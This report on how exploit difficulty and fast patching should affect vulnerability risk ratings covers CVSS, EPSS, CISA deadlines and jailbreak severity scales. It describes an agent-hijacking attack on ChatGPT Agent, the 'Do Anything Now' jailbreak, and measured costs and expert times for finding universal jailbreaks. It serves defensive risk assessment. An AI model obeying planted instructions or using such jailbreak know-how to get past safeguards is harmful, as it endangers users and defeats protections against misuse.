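# When a vulnerability is hard to exploit or quickly patched: what that says about risk

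## Vulnerability, severity and risk: the terms a rating depends on

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its safeguards should prevent. Software companies, government agencies and AI developers rate the vulnerabilities they learn of, partly because they can't fix everything at once. They often give a lower rating if exploiting the flaw takes rare skill, or if the developer fixed it soon after finding out. Both facts are relevant to risk, but assessors can easily find them more reassuring than they should, especially when using words like "severe", "unlikely" and "low risk" without distinguishing between them.

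A case from 2025 involved vulnerabilities that were both hard to exploit and quickly patched. That July, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two vulnerabilities and at first thought the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they got round those protections by adding an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the AI agent reads and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.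 CAISI reported the attack, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

OpenAI's account includes neither a risk rating nor the time the experts needed. Suppose they needed five days, and an assessor then rated the matter "low risk: experts only, fixed within a day". Whether that rating is right depends on what the assessor meant by "low risk".

### What the words mean

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. For a while the CAISI team had two vulnerabilities but no exploit, and they judged them unexploitable. They discovered they were wrong through further work on the attack.

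Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in itself, regardless of which system it is in or who is attacking. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a session and impersonate its user would count as severe almost anywhere. The software company Red Hat takes roughly this approach when it rates flaws in the AI models it supplies. Its staff base the rating on a technical analysis of the flaw, without considering the current threat level, and don't change it if someone later releases an exploit.

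Severity is not the same as risk. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a healthcare organisation with two flaws. One is critical and affects a laboratory instrument on an isolated network. The other is moderate, but it lets people bypass the login on an internet-facing patient portal. The portal flaw is more pressing despite its lower score, because attackers can reach the portal but not the instrument.

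Risk combines how likely harm is with how large it would be. Most of the definitions in *risk*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), take this form. Under one of them, likelihood depends on how easy the exploit is and how often attackers are currently going after the target.

In the ChatGPT Agent case, the 50% figure is only one part of likelihood, the chance that an attempt succeeds once a skilled team has finished building the attack. Likelihood also depends on how many people would build the attack and pick a victim, which the figure doesn't measure. Rolling Thunder Security, in a summary of NIST's guide to risk assessment, divides likelihood the same way, into the probability that an event occurs and the probability that it succeeds against existing controls. Impact is separate from likelihood, and here it varies with the victim, since a user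 logged in to a bank has more to lose than one logged in to a recipe site.

Inherent risk is the risk before counting any safeguards or fixes, and residual risk is what remains after counting them. An assessor who writes "low risk" the day after the fix may mean that the residual risk from these two flaws is now close to zero. That is probably true, but it would be just as true of a catastrophic flaw the day after a complete fix. The assessor may instead mean that the flaws posed little risk while they were open, but the fix is much weaker evidence of that.

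Organizations use these terms differently. Red Hat reserves "vulnerability" for flaws that threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and treats harmful content as a separate matter of "AI safety". This report uses the word for both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a "severity" scale for attacks on AI safeguards. The scale includes how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, which is part of likelihood under the definitions above. An assessor therefore needs to check whether a rating already accounts for how hard a flaw is to exploit before lowering it for that reason.

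### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

In AI systems the flaw is often a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, uses the well-known early example of "Do Anything Now", a passage of text that people could add to almost any forbidden request to make ChatGPT answer it. This was a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one request or a few.

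Developers try to stop jailbreaks with classifier safeguards, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block harmful ones. An attacker then has to fool the classifier as well as the model. Classifiers sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

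Red-teaming, which CAISI was doing with ChatGPT Agent, means making authorised attempts to break a system to find its flaws. Red-teamers often get help that a criminal would not. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave the testers non-public details of the design and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

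A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In early 2026 it reported that, on average, more than a hundred people a month had been trying to find one since the previous May. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks were among the problems vendors most often declared out of scope.

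### A simple model of expected harm

The rest of the analysis uses one formula:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success**

The number of attempts includes every attempt attackers make while the flaw is open. The chance of success and the harm per success are averages over those attempts. In NIST's terms, the number of attempts and the chance of success together make up the likelihood, and the harm per success is the impact.

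In a hypothetical case, a flaw stays open for 100 days and attackers make 40 attempts in that time. Half of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1,000, so the expected harm is 40 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $20,000.

If the same flaw were hard to exploit, fewer people would be able to attack it and fewer would think it worth the trouble. With only 2 attempts, each with a one in ten chance of success because the attack is delicate, expected harm would fall to 2 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $200. Exploit difficulty (the skill, time, money, access and luck an attacker needs) can therefore reduce both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, which is why it can justify a large downgrade when the facts support it.

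If the developer in the easy version instead closes the flaw after 10 days, and attempts come at a steady rate, attackers make 4 attempts and expected harm is 4 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $2,000. Patching faster reduces the number of attempts because attackers have less time to make them, but it doesn't change the chance that an attempt succeeds while the flaw is open. The 10 days start when the flaw is created, which may be long before the developer hears of it.

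Neither the difficulty of exploiting a vulnerability nor a quick patch changes the harm from each successful attack. If each success of the difficult attack cost $100,000 instead of $1,000, its expected harm would be $20,000, the same as for the easy attack.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 used a similar breakdown for the risk that AI models take harmful actions their developers did not intend. It factored that risk into the probability of an occurrence, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of harm left unmitigated. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted this as an accounting identity but questioned whether anyone could measure the parts. The same problem applies to vulnerabilities. For most flaws nobody knows even roughly how many attempts there are, and a result calculated from guessed factors is also a guess. The formula is more useful for checking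 an argument than for producing a figure, because anyone who wants to lower a rating has to name the factor that is smaller than it looked and give evidence for it.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument from difficulty runs:

1. Few people can exploit this flaw.
2. Those few are unlikely to try.
3. So harm from this flaw is unlikely.

The argument needs both premises, and they require different evidence. How many people can exploit a flaw depends on the skill, tools and access it takes, while whether those people will try depends on their motives and on what else they could attack with the same effort. In the ChatGPT Agent case, the five days of expert work would help show how many people could exploit the flaw, but not whether they would try.

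The conclusion is also only about likelihood. To get from "harm is unlikely" to "the risk is low", the assessor has to assume that the harm would not be large enough to outweigh its small probability. People tend to leave this assumption unstated. It hardly needs stating for a flaw that exposes one user's shopping account, but it may be the most important assumption when a jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon.

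The argument from speed runs:

1. The developer fixed this flaw quickly.
2. So little harm could come of it.
3. So the system's risk is low.

This argument concludes that "little harm could come of" one flaw and that "the system's risk is low." The second conclusion covers everything that could go wrong with the product, including flaws that nobody has found yet, so it does not follow from the first, even if the first is sound.

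The risk of a system is roughly the sum of the expected harm from all its flaws, though attackers can also combine flaws, as CAISI did with two that had looked useless. Suppose a system has twenty flaws, each with an expected harm of $20,000, for a total of $400,000. If the developer finds one and fixes it before anybody uses it, the total falls to $380,000. An assessor who looks only at the repaired flaw sees a risk of zero, and may well write "low" on a form that readers will take to describe the whole product.

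In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said in the same announcement that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The two statements are compatible because the 99% figure covers only one technique. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), written for the security vendor 0DIN, reported that eleven previously known jailbreaks had worked on Fable 5 on its first day. A fix for Amazon's technique does not show that those eleven were fixed. The count of eleven also does not show that the system was dangerous, since a jailbreak may unlock very little, and Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor.

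An assessor who wants to draw a conclusion about the system has to argue for it separately. Anthropic tried to do so in its Risk Report of February 2026, which rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from already known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company argued that highly effective universal jailbreaks against its classifiers were hard to find, since they were rare in public and even fairly extensive red-teaming turned up only a limited number. It had also fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks reported to it, though more slowly than it had hoped. It added that many of the known jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one might also close others that nobody had discovered. Whether or not this last argument is strong, it is the right kind for a claim about the system because it covers undiscovered jailbreaks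 as well as reported ones.

Six months later Anthropic revised the rating because of a gap that the February assessment had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and give feedback, which roughly 50,000 people could access. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that this gap had raised real-world risk. But it also wrote that finding the gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

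## How rating systems count exploit difficulty and available fixes

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US non-profit FIRST, is the most widely used rating for software flaws. It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, where 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10 is Critical. Version 3.1 is a good place to start because it has separate terms for how hard an attack is and whether a fix exists, so anyone can calculate how much each changes the score.

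### One flaw scored four ways

An analyst using version 3.1 first works out a base score, which describes the flaw itself and should not change over time. FIRST builds it from an impact part, for the damage a successful attack does, and an exploitability part, for how easy the attack is:

**exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction**

Each term on the right is a number that FIRST has assigned to a description. Attack vector is 0.85 if the attacker can work over the internet and 0.2 if they need physical access to the device, because FIRST assumes more people can do the first than the second. Privileges required is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.27 if they need an administrator's. User interaction is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 otherwise. Attack complexity is 0.77 if it is low, meaning the attacker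 can expect the attack to work every time, and 0.44 if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control.

Anyone on the internet can exploit some flaws without an account or any help from the victim, and can then read all the data, change it and shut the service down. Such a flaw has a base score of 9.8 if attack complexity is low and 8.1 if it is high. The base score here is the sum of exploitability and impact. Impact is about 5.9 in both cases. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, with low complexity, and about 2.2 with high complexity.

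The analyst can then multiply the base score by a factor called Remediation Level. The factor is 1 if there is no fix, 0.97 for an unofficial workaround, 0.96 for a temporary fix from the vendor and 0.95 for an official fix. FIRST rounds the results up to one decimal place.

| | No fix | Official fix |
|---|---|---|
| Low attack complexity | 9.8 (Critical) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| High attack complexity | 8.1 (High) | 7.7 (High) |

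Being hard to exploit and having an official fix don't make this flaw Low, even together, because no flaw with full impact can score Low in CVSS version 3.1. If the attacker needs physical access, administrator rights, a cooperating victim and difficult conditions, the exploitability subscore falls to about 0.1, but the base score is still 6.0. An official fix, plus the largest reductions the system allows for missing exploit code and for doubts about the report, lowers the score to 4.8, which is still Medium. An official fix by itself can move a flaw into the Low band only if its base score was 4.0 or 4.1.

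These high scores don't prove that hard, patched flaws are risky. The scores stay high largely because CVSS adds exploitability to impact. The expected-harm formula multiplies its factors, so difficulty can cut the result a hundredfold, but in CVSS it can lower a score of 9.8 by less than four points. FIRST states in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. Still, an assessor who rates such a flaw "low" can't cite CVSS in support and needs other evidence about attackers and victims.

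CVSS also defines difficulty more narrowly than most people do. Analysts must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target system well. An attack that works every time for someone who knows how is rated low in complexity, even if only a few people know how. The time the CAISI experts took to find the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent would therefore not lower a CVSS score.

### What version 4.0 changed

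FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023 and left out Remediation Level. The only explanation in the user guide is a parenthesis noting that the value was "usually O", for official fix. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a security vendor's review of the preview version, says FIRST removed the metric because analysts almost always gave it the same value. The version 3.1 specification, by contrast, described the typical vulnerability as unpatched when first published.

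If nearly every flaw's score gets the same 5% reduction, the reduction doesn't help anyone decide which flaw to deal with first. The existence of a patch is also a weak reason to call a flaw low risk, since most flaws that other people rate High or Critical have patches too. A fast patch distinguishes a flaw more than the mere existence of a patch does, but neither version of CVSS records how long the developer took.

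Version 4.0 also splits difficulty into two metrics. Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker has to get round, such as shuffling a program's memory layout so that attackers can't predict where things are. A new metric, attack requirements, covers incidental obstacles, such as having to hit a brief gap between two operations. Version 3.1 lowered the score equally for both, although FIRST considers defeating a defence much harder than repeating an attack until the timing works. Under version 4.0, getting past ChatGPT Agent's other protections would probably count as high complexity. The time an attack takes still would not count, because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, excludes both time and the number of attempts from attack complexity.

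Exploit Maturity is the one remaining adjustment for what attackers are doing. Its highest value, Attacked, applies if there are reports of attacks or if somebody has built tools that make the attack easy. Proof-of-Concept applies if demonstration code is public but nobody knows of any attacks or such tools. Unreported applies if nobody knows of any public demonstration code, attacks, or such tools. If the analyst leaves the metric blank, the calculation treats the flaw as Attacked.

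The default assumption that exploits exist is wrong for most flaws. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of catalogued vulnerabilities with known exploits at only three to five percent. But the default is sensible, because an organisation that wants the lower score has to look for exploits first. Similarly, when a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) score the worst case.

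Public databases and vendors usually publish only the base score and leave the rest of the scoring to whoever runs the software. In an example from the implementation guide, a flaw has a base score of 9.3 in version 4.0. It scores 8.7 behind a firewall, and 7.7 if there is also a system that recognises and blocks the attack. A customer who sees 9.3 in a database and 7.7 in a company's own report may therefore be looking at the same flaw. For this reason, FIRST asks people to label their scores, with CVSS-B for a base score alone and CVSS-BTE for one that also accounts for threats and the local environment. It considers CVSS-BTE scores "much closer" to risk. It also recommends checking that a protection works before lowering a score because of it, which is good advice for any assessor.

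### Systems that predict attacks or set deadlines

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates the figure every day from data such as the vendor, the flaw's age, online discussion of it and whether exploit code is public. EPSS comes closer than CVSS to testing the argument that flaws which are hard to exploit pose little risk, because it estimates how likely attacks are rather than how difficult they would be. However, it doesn't measure the harm an attack would cause or account for an organisation's own defences.

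The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives an instruction instead of a numerical score. An analyst reaches the instruction by answering a few questions in order, following a decision tree. In the version used by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, the analyst assesses whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work and to the public. The instructions range from "Track", which means patching on the normal schedule, to "Act", which means involving senior leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

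In June 2026 CISA turned this approach into an order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that binds federal civilian agencies, sets patching deadlines by four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control?

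CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for all sixteen combinations. (CERT/CC is a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.) Set out in pairs, they show how much extra time an agency gets when attackers can't automate the attack:

| In the exploited catalogue? | Publicly exposed? | Control gained | Deadline if attackers can't automate it | Deadline if they can |
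|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

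Difficulty of this kind gives the agency extra time in six of the eight rows. It gives none in the last row, where attackers have already exploited the flaw, the flaw gives them total control, and the system is open to the internet. The agency then has three days whether or not anyone can automate the attack. This seems right, because difficulty is a reason to doubt that anyone will manage an attack, and that reason is much weaker once somebody has.

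Whether an attack can be automated is also separate from how much skill it takes to develop. An expert might need a month to develop an attack that a script can then repeat against thousands of systems. Under the directive, the flaw still counts as automatable, and the time the expert needed doesn't affect the deadline.

In three of the sixteen combinations, the agency must patch within three days and also run a forensic check to see whether an adversary compromised the system before the patch was applied (CISA, 2026). A patch stops new attacks through the flaw, but however quickly it is installed, it doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside or return the data they took. None of the four questions is about how quickly the vendor produced the patch. The deadlines are for the agency to install it, and CISA warned that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release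 of a patch and an attack.

### Ratings for AI models and jailbreaks

Unlike EPSS scores, Red Hat's severity ratings for AI models don't change when an exploit appears, even if there is no fix yet. Staff consider ease of attack only when they set the rating. They rate a flaw Critical if attackers could easily exploit it to read, change or delete other users' data, or to act with another user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the attack needs the user's involvement, the rating is Important.

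Nobody can get a fixed rating lowered by pointing out that no exploit is public yet. But the rating also doesn't change when attacks begin, so customers need to learn about attacks elsewhere. Red Hat's scale doesn't cover harmful content, so many jailbreaks would get no rating.

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in 2026, after a dispute with the US government over how serious the jailbreaks found in Claude Fable 5 were. The scale rates jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to run an attack once they know the technique. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

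Exploit difficulty enters the score twice, through discoverability and ease of weaponization, and the two ratings can differ widely. For example, a jailbreak might take specialists months to find but consist of one paragraph that anyone can paste. It would score high on ease of weaponization and zero on discoverability, at least until the paragraph leaked. A technique can also score zero on discoverability because a trusted person who reported it is keeping it confidential. The lower score then depends on continued secrecy, and an assessor should probably note that beside the score.

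The analyst adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. A zero for discoverability adds nothing to the total but doesn't stop the scoring.

This sum sets the minimum level. Reviewers can raise it if they think the sum understates the real-world risk, but they can't lower it. They can't take off another level even on the grounds that "only experts could do this", which is reasonable because two of the axes already account for expertise. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise the level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may combine with other open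 findings into something materially worse. Or it may rely on a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

So the time a fix takes can raise the severity level but not lower it. This looks lopsided under the expected-harm formula, since a shorter exposure window means fewer attempts, but there is a practical case for it. Developers use the severity level to decide how urgently to respond, so lowering it because a quick response is expected would weaken the reason to respond quickly. A completed fix can be counted in the residual risk instead.

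Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak's score would have reflected a capability that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

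A CJS level is a judgement about a particular date. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell today would score zero because it would add nothing to what attackers can already do, but a computer still running the vulnerable software would be no safer as a result. CVSS would still give Log4Shell the same base score, because it rates the flaw rather than the help someone had in finding it.

The four axes that CNAS proposed to the US government in June 2026 measure similar things. Universality roughly matches breadth, but it concerns jailbreaks that work across whole subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons, and not only across kinds of cyberattack. Unlocks is how dangerous the released material is, from things already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach, so it also depends on a baseline. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak,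 from a single sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a prompt from a public page. This one axis covers most of what Anthropic divides between discoverability and ease of weaponization.

The remaining CNAS axis, depth, has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single question and answer from those that last through a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. An attack that needs forty steps is harder to carry out with a jailbreak that fails after one answer, so depth is arguably another measure of difficulty. CNAS gives no rule for combining the axes into a level, and no axis includes credit for a fix. Patching is one of the responses the government can choose after it has judged the severity.

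### How far the ratings disagree

The rating systems count the same facts in different ways, so it is not surprising that they disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems' ratings of 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months in its regular monthly updates. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic model that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history. Agreement among the four was very low. They ranked different flaws as the most urgent, and they often put so many in the same category that it was little help in choosing between them. The type of flaw didn't explain the pattern.

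Some disagreement between the ratings is harmless. CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures likelihood of exploitation, so a devastating flaw that nobody is likely to attack should score high on CVSS and low on EPSS. The disagreement becomes a problem when an assessor reports only the lowest rating as the risk. Because the four systems barely agree, at least one rating will often be low.

EPSS did badly on a more direct test. Koscinski and colleagues checked what it had predicted for flaws before they entered CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Fewer than 20% had ever received a probability above 50%. CVSS, which isn't designed to predict attacks, tended to give these flaws higher scores.

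This is a fair warning against treating a low EPSS score as proof that a flaw won't be exploited, but it is weaker evidence against EPSS than it sounds. If only a few percent of flaws ever have known exploits, a 20% chance of exploitation within 30 days is already unusually high, and accurate forecasts might rarely exceed 50%. The CVSS result also needs some caution, because a system that gives high scores to a great many flaws will give them to most of the exploited ones.

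Organisations often combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of harm along the other. Each square has a label such as Low, Medium or High. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix like this can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.

A risk matrix can rate one flaw above another that has far greater expected harm. Suppose a matrix has two bands for likelihood, divided at 10%, and two for harm, divided at $100,000. It rates a flaw High if both are in the upper band, Low if both are in the lower band, and Medium otherwise. One flaw is easy to exploit and has a 20% chance of causing $150,000 of harm. Its expected harm is $30,000, and the matrix rates it High. Another flaw takes rare skill to exploit and has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The matrix rates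 it Medium, although its expected harm is $1 million, more than thirty times as much.

The error comes from the bands, which treat all harm above $100,000 as the same. The second flaw therefore loses a level for being unlikely but gains nothing for being hundreds of times more destructive. Cox found that risk matrices do worst when likely harms tend to be small and unlikely ones large, and that their rankings can then be worse than random. Flaws that only a few experts can exploit, but that could cause enormous damage, fit that description closely. An assessor would do better to estimate the probability and size of the harm from such flaws, even with wide ranges, than to pick a cell in a matrix.

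## What "hard to exploit" means, and when it justifies a lower rating

To estimate how likely an attack is, an assessor has to know what makes it hard. Attackers may struggle to find the flaw, or find it easily but struggle to turn it into a working exploit. The exploit may require skill every time someone uses it, require access that few people have, or fail most of the time. These obstacles hold back different attackers, and some obstacles disappear once one person has overcome them.

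### Five kinds of difficulty

Suppose a payroll program has a flaw that lets an attacker copy every employee's bank details. Specialists need three weeks to find the flaw and another week to write an exploit, which is a short script. The script works only from inside the company's network. It also depends on exact timing, so it succeeds about once in a hundred tries.

| Kind of difficulty | In this example | When attackers face it |
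|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Three weeks of specialist work | Only until somebody shares the flaw |
| Building the exploit | One more week | Only until somebody shares the exploit |
| Using the exploit | Running a script | In every attack |
| Gaining access | Getting onto the company's network | With every new victim |
| Low chance of success | One in a hundred | In every attempt |

The statement that the attack "took experts a month" covers only the first two rows. It is a good reason to expect few attackers while the experts keep the script to themselves. If they publish it or somebody steals it, the next attacker needs a few minutes and no special knowledge. That attacker still has to get onto the network and still fails 99 times in 100, so these two obstacles are safer grounds for a lower rating.

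Jailbreaks are especially easy to copy compared with how hard they are to find, because many of them are just text. The AI research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its account of the results, compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI thought a person could find these components in about fifteen minutes.

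Some exploits are hard to copy even after publication because they need adjusting for each target, which takes a lot of skill. An assessor can check for this by giving the write-up to a competent person who had no part in the discovery and measuring how long they take to repeat the attack. That time is a better guide to the number of possible attackers than the time the discoverers took.

### How a small chance adds up

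If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n, so:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

For the payroll script, p is 0.01, so a single try has a 1% chance of working. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one works. If each try takes a second, the attacker can make 300 tries in five minutes, which raises that chance to 95%.

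An assessor can lower a rating for a 1% success rate only if something keeps the number of attempts small. If every failed attempt crashes the program and brings IT staff to investigate, the attacker may get only two or three tries. A con artist who has to phone a different employee for each attempt may be similarly limited.

The expected-harm formula counts 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, as one success on average. That is the right figure when each success does new harm. When the first success does nearly all the damage, such as when the attacker copies the whole database, the 63% chance of at least one success is more useful.

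Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because defenders notice them. OpenAI reported that near the end of UK AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the testers could find universal attacks only with sophisticated techniques that set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

Suppose an attack on an AI model works 1% of the time and each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban. Without bans, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. With bans, the chance of succeeding before being banned is about 17%. But if the attacker can open ten accounts one after another, it rises to about 84%. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to come back after a ban.

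Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. An exploit with a 1% success rate might work every time on one server in a hundred, because of how its owner set it up, and never on the rest. Trying it 100 times on the same server would then be no better than trying it once, so a single server is much safer from repeated attempts than the formula suggests. But if any server will do, an attacker who tries the exploit once on each of 100 randomly chosen servers still has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one, the same as the formula gives.

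Attackers also learn from failure, so their chance of success rises over time. Before relying on a low success rate, an assessor should therefore find out why the unsuccessful attempts failed.

### Difficulty as a price

To measure difficulty, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against the four models and estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. A jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

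Difficulty protects against attackers who can't afford the attack, but does very little to stop the others. A cost of $58 deters almost nobody. A cost of $14,000 would deter a bored teenager, and probably a fraudster who hopes to make a few hundred dollars, but not an intelligence agency or a criminal gang that expects a million-dollar ransom.

How much this lowers risk depends on which attackers do the harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to exploit a flaw. Of these, 990 can spend up to $1,000 each, and the other ten can spend $1 million each. Raising the cost of the attack from $100 to $14,000 shuts out 99% of them. If all 1,000 would do equal harm, expected harm also falls by 99%. If each of the ten rich attackers would do 1,000 times as much harm as each of the others, it falls by only 9%.

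"Only a well-funded group could do this" is therefore a much better argument about vandalism or petty fraud than about espionage or biological weapons, where a well-funded group may be the attacker the assessor was worried about.

FAR.AI's prices also have limits. They are based on a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. They measure the cost of finding a jailbreak with one toolkit, and FAR.AI points out that nobody would pay these prices on a market. An attacker also pays only once, so a $14,000 jailbreak used a thousand times costs $14 per use.

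Some attackers will give up on a well-defended model and try a weaker one. The stronger model's developer can fairly count this as a reduction in its own risk, since fewer people will attack its model. A government estimating the likelihood of a chemical attack can't do the same, because the attacker may get the same help elsewhere for $58.

### How long experts take to jailbreak AI models

UK AISI measures how hard a vulnerability is to exploit by the time its own experts need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. Testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to find one for the second, roughly 40 times as much expert effort.

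The safeguards clearly improved, but the two times measure different things, because the testers only had to find and apply a public attack on the first system and had to invent one for the second. If they had published the new attack, the next person might again have needed only 10 minutes, at least until the developer responded. Once the testers had them, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

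The difficulty also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, UK AISI's Xander Davies said his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He attributed the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few subjects. An assessor who reads that a model "takes experts five hours to jailbreak" should therefore ask which requests the experts were making, because the biology figure doesn't apply to a jailbreak that helps with fraud.

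Hacking requests were among the less well defended in later tests. According to The Decoder, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on all the malicious hacking requests in the test, including multi-step tasks. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. Automation has also reduced the human effort required. In February 2026, AISI announced that it could generate universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

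OpenAI considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model. It tries to make them difficult to discover, and doesn't claim to have removed them. For AI models, then, "hard to exploit" often describes the goal of the safeguards, and a low rating based on it assumes that the safeguards are meeting that goal.

These times are hard to convert into a number of attackers, and Davies called time a rough metric. For GPT-5.6, the testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Outsiders have none of this and would need longer, and AISI expects that novices would need far longer than experts. But six hours is less than a working day. Most people lack the skill, not the time, and a determined group can hire or develop the skill. OpenAI also notes that its regular outside testers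 build up knowledge from one model to the next, and persistent attackers presumably do too.

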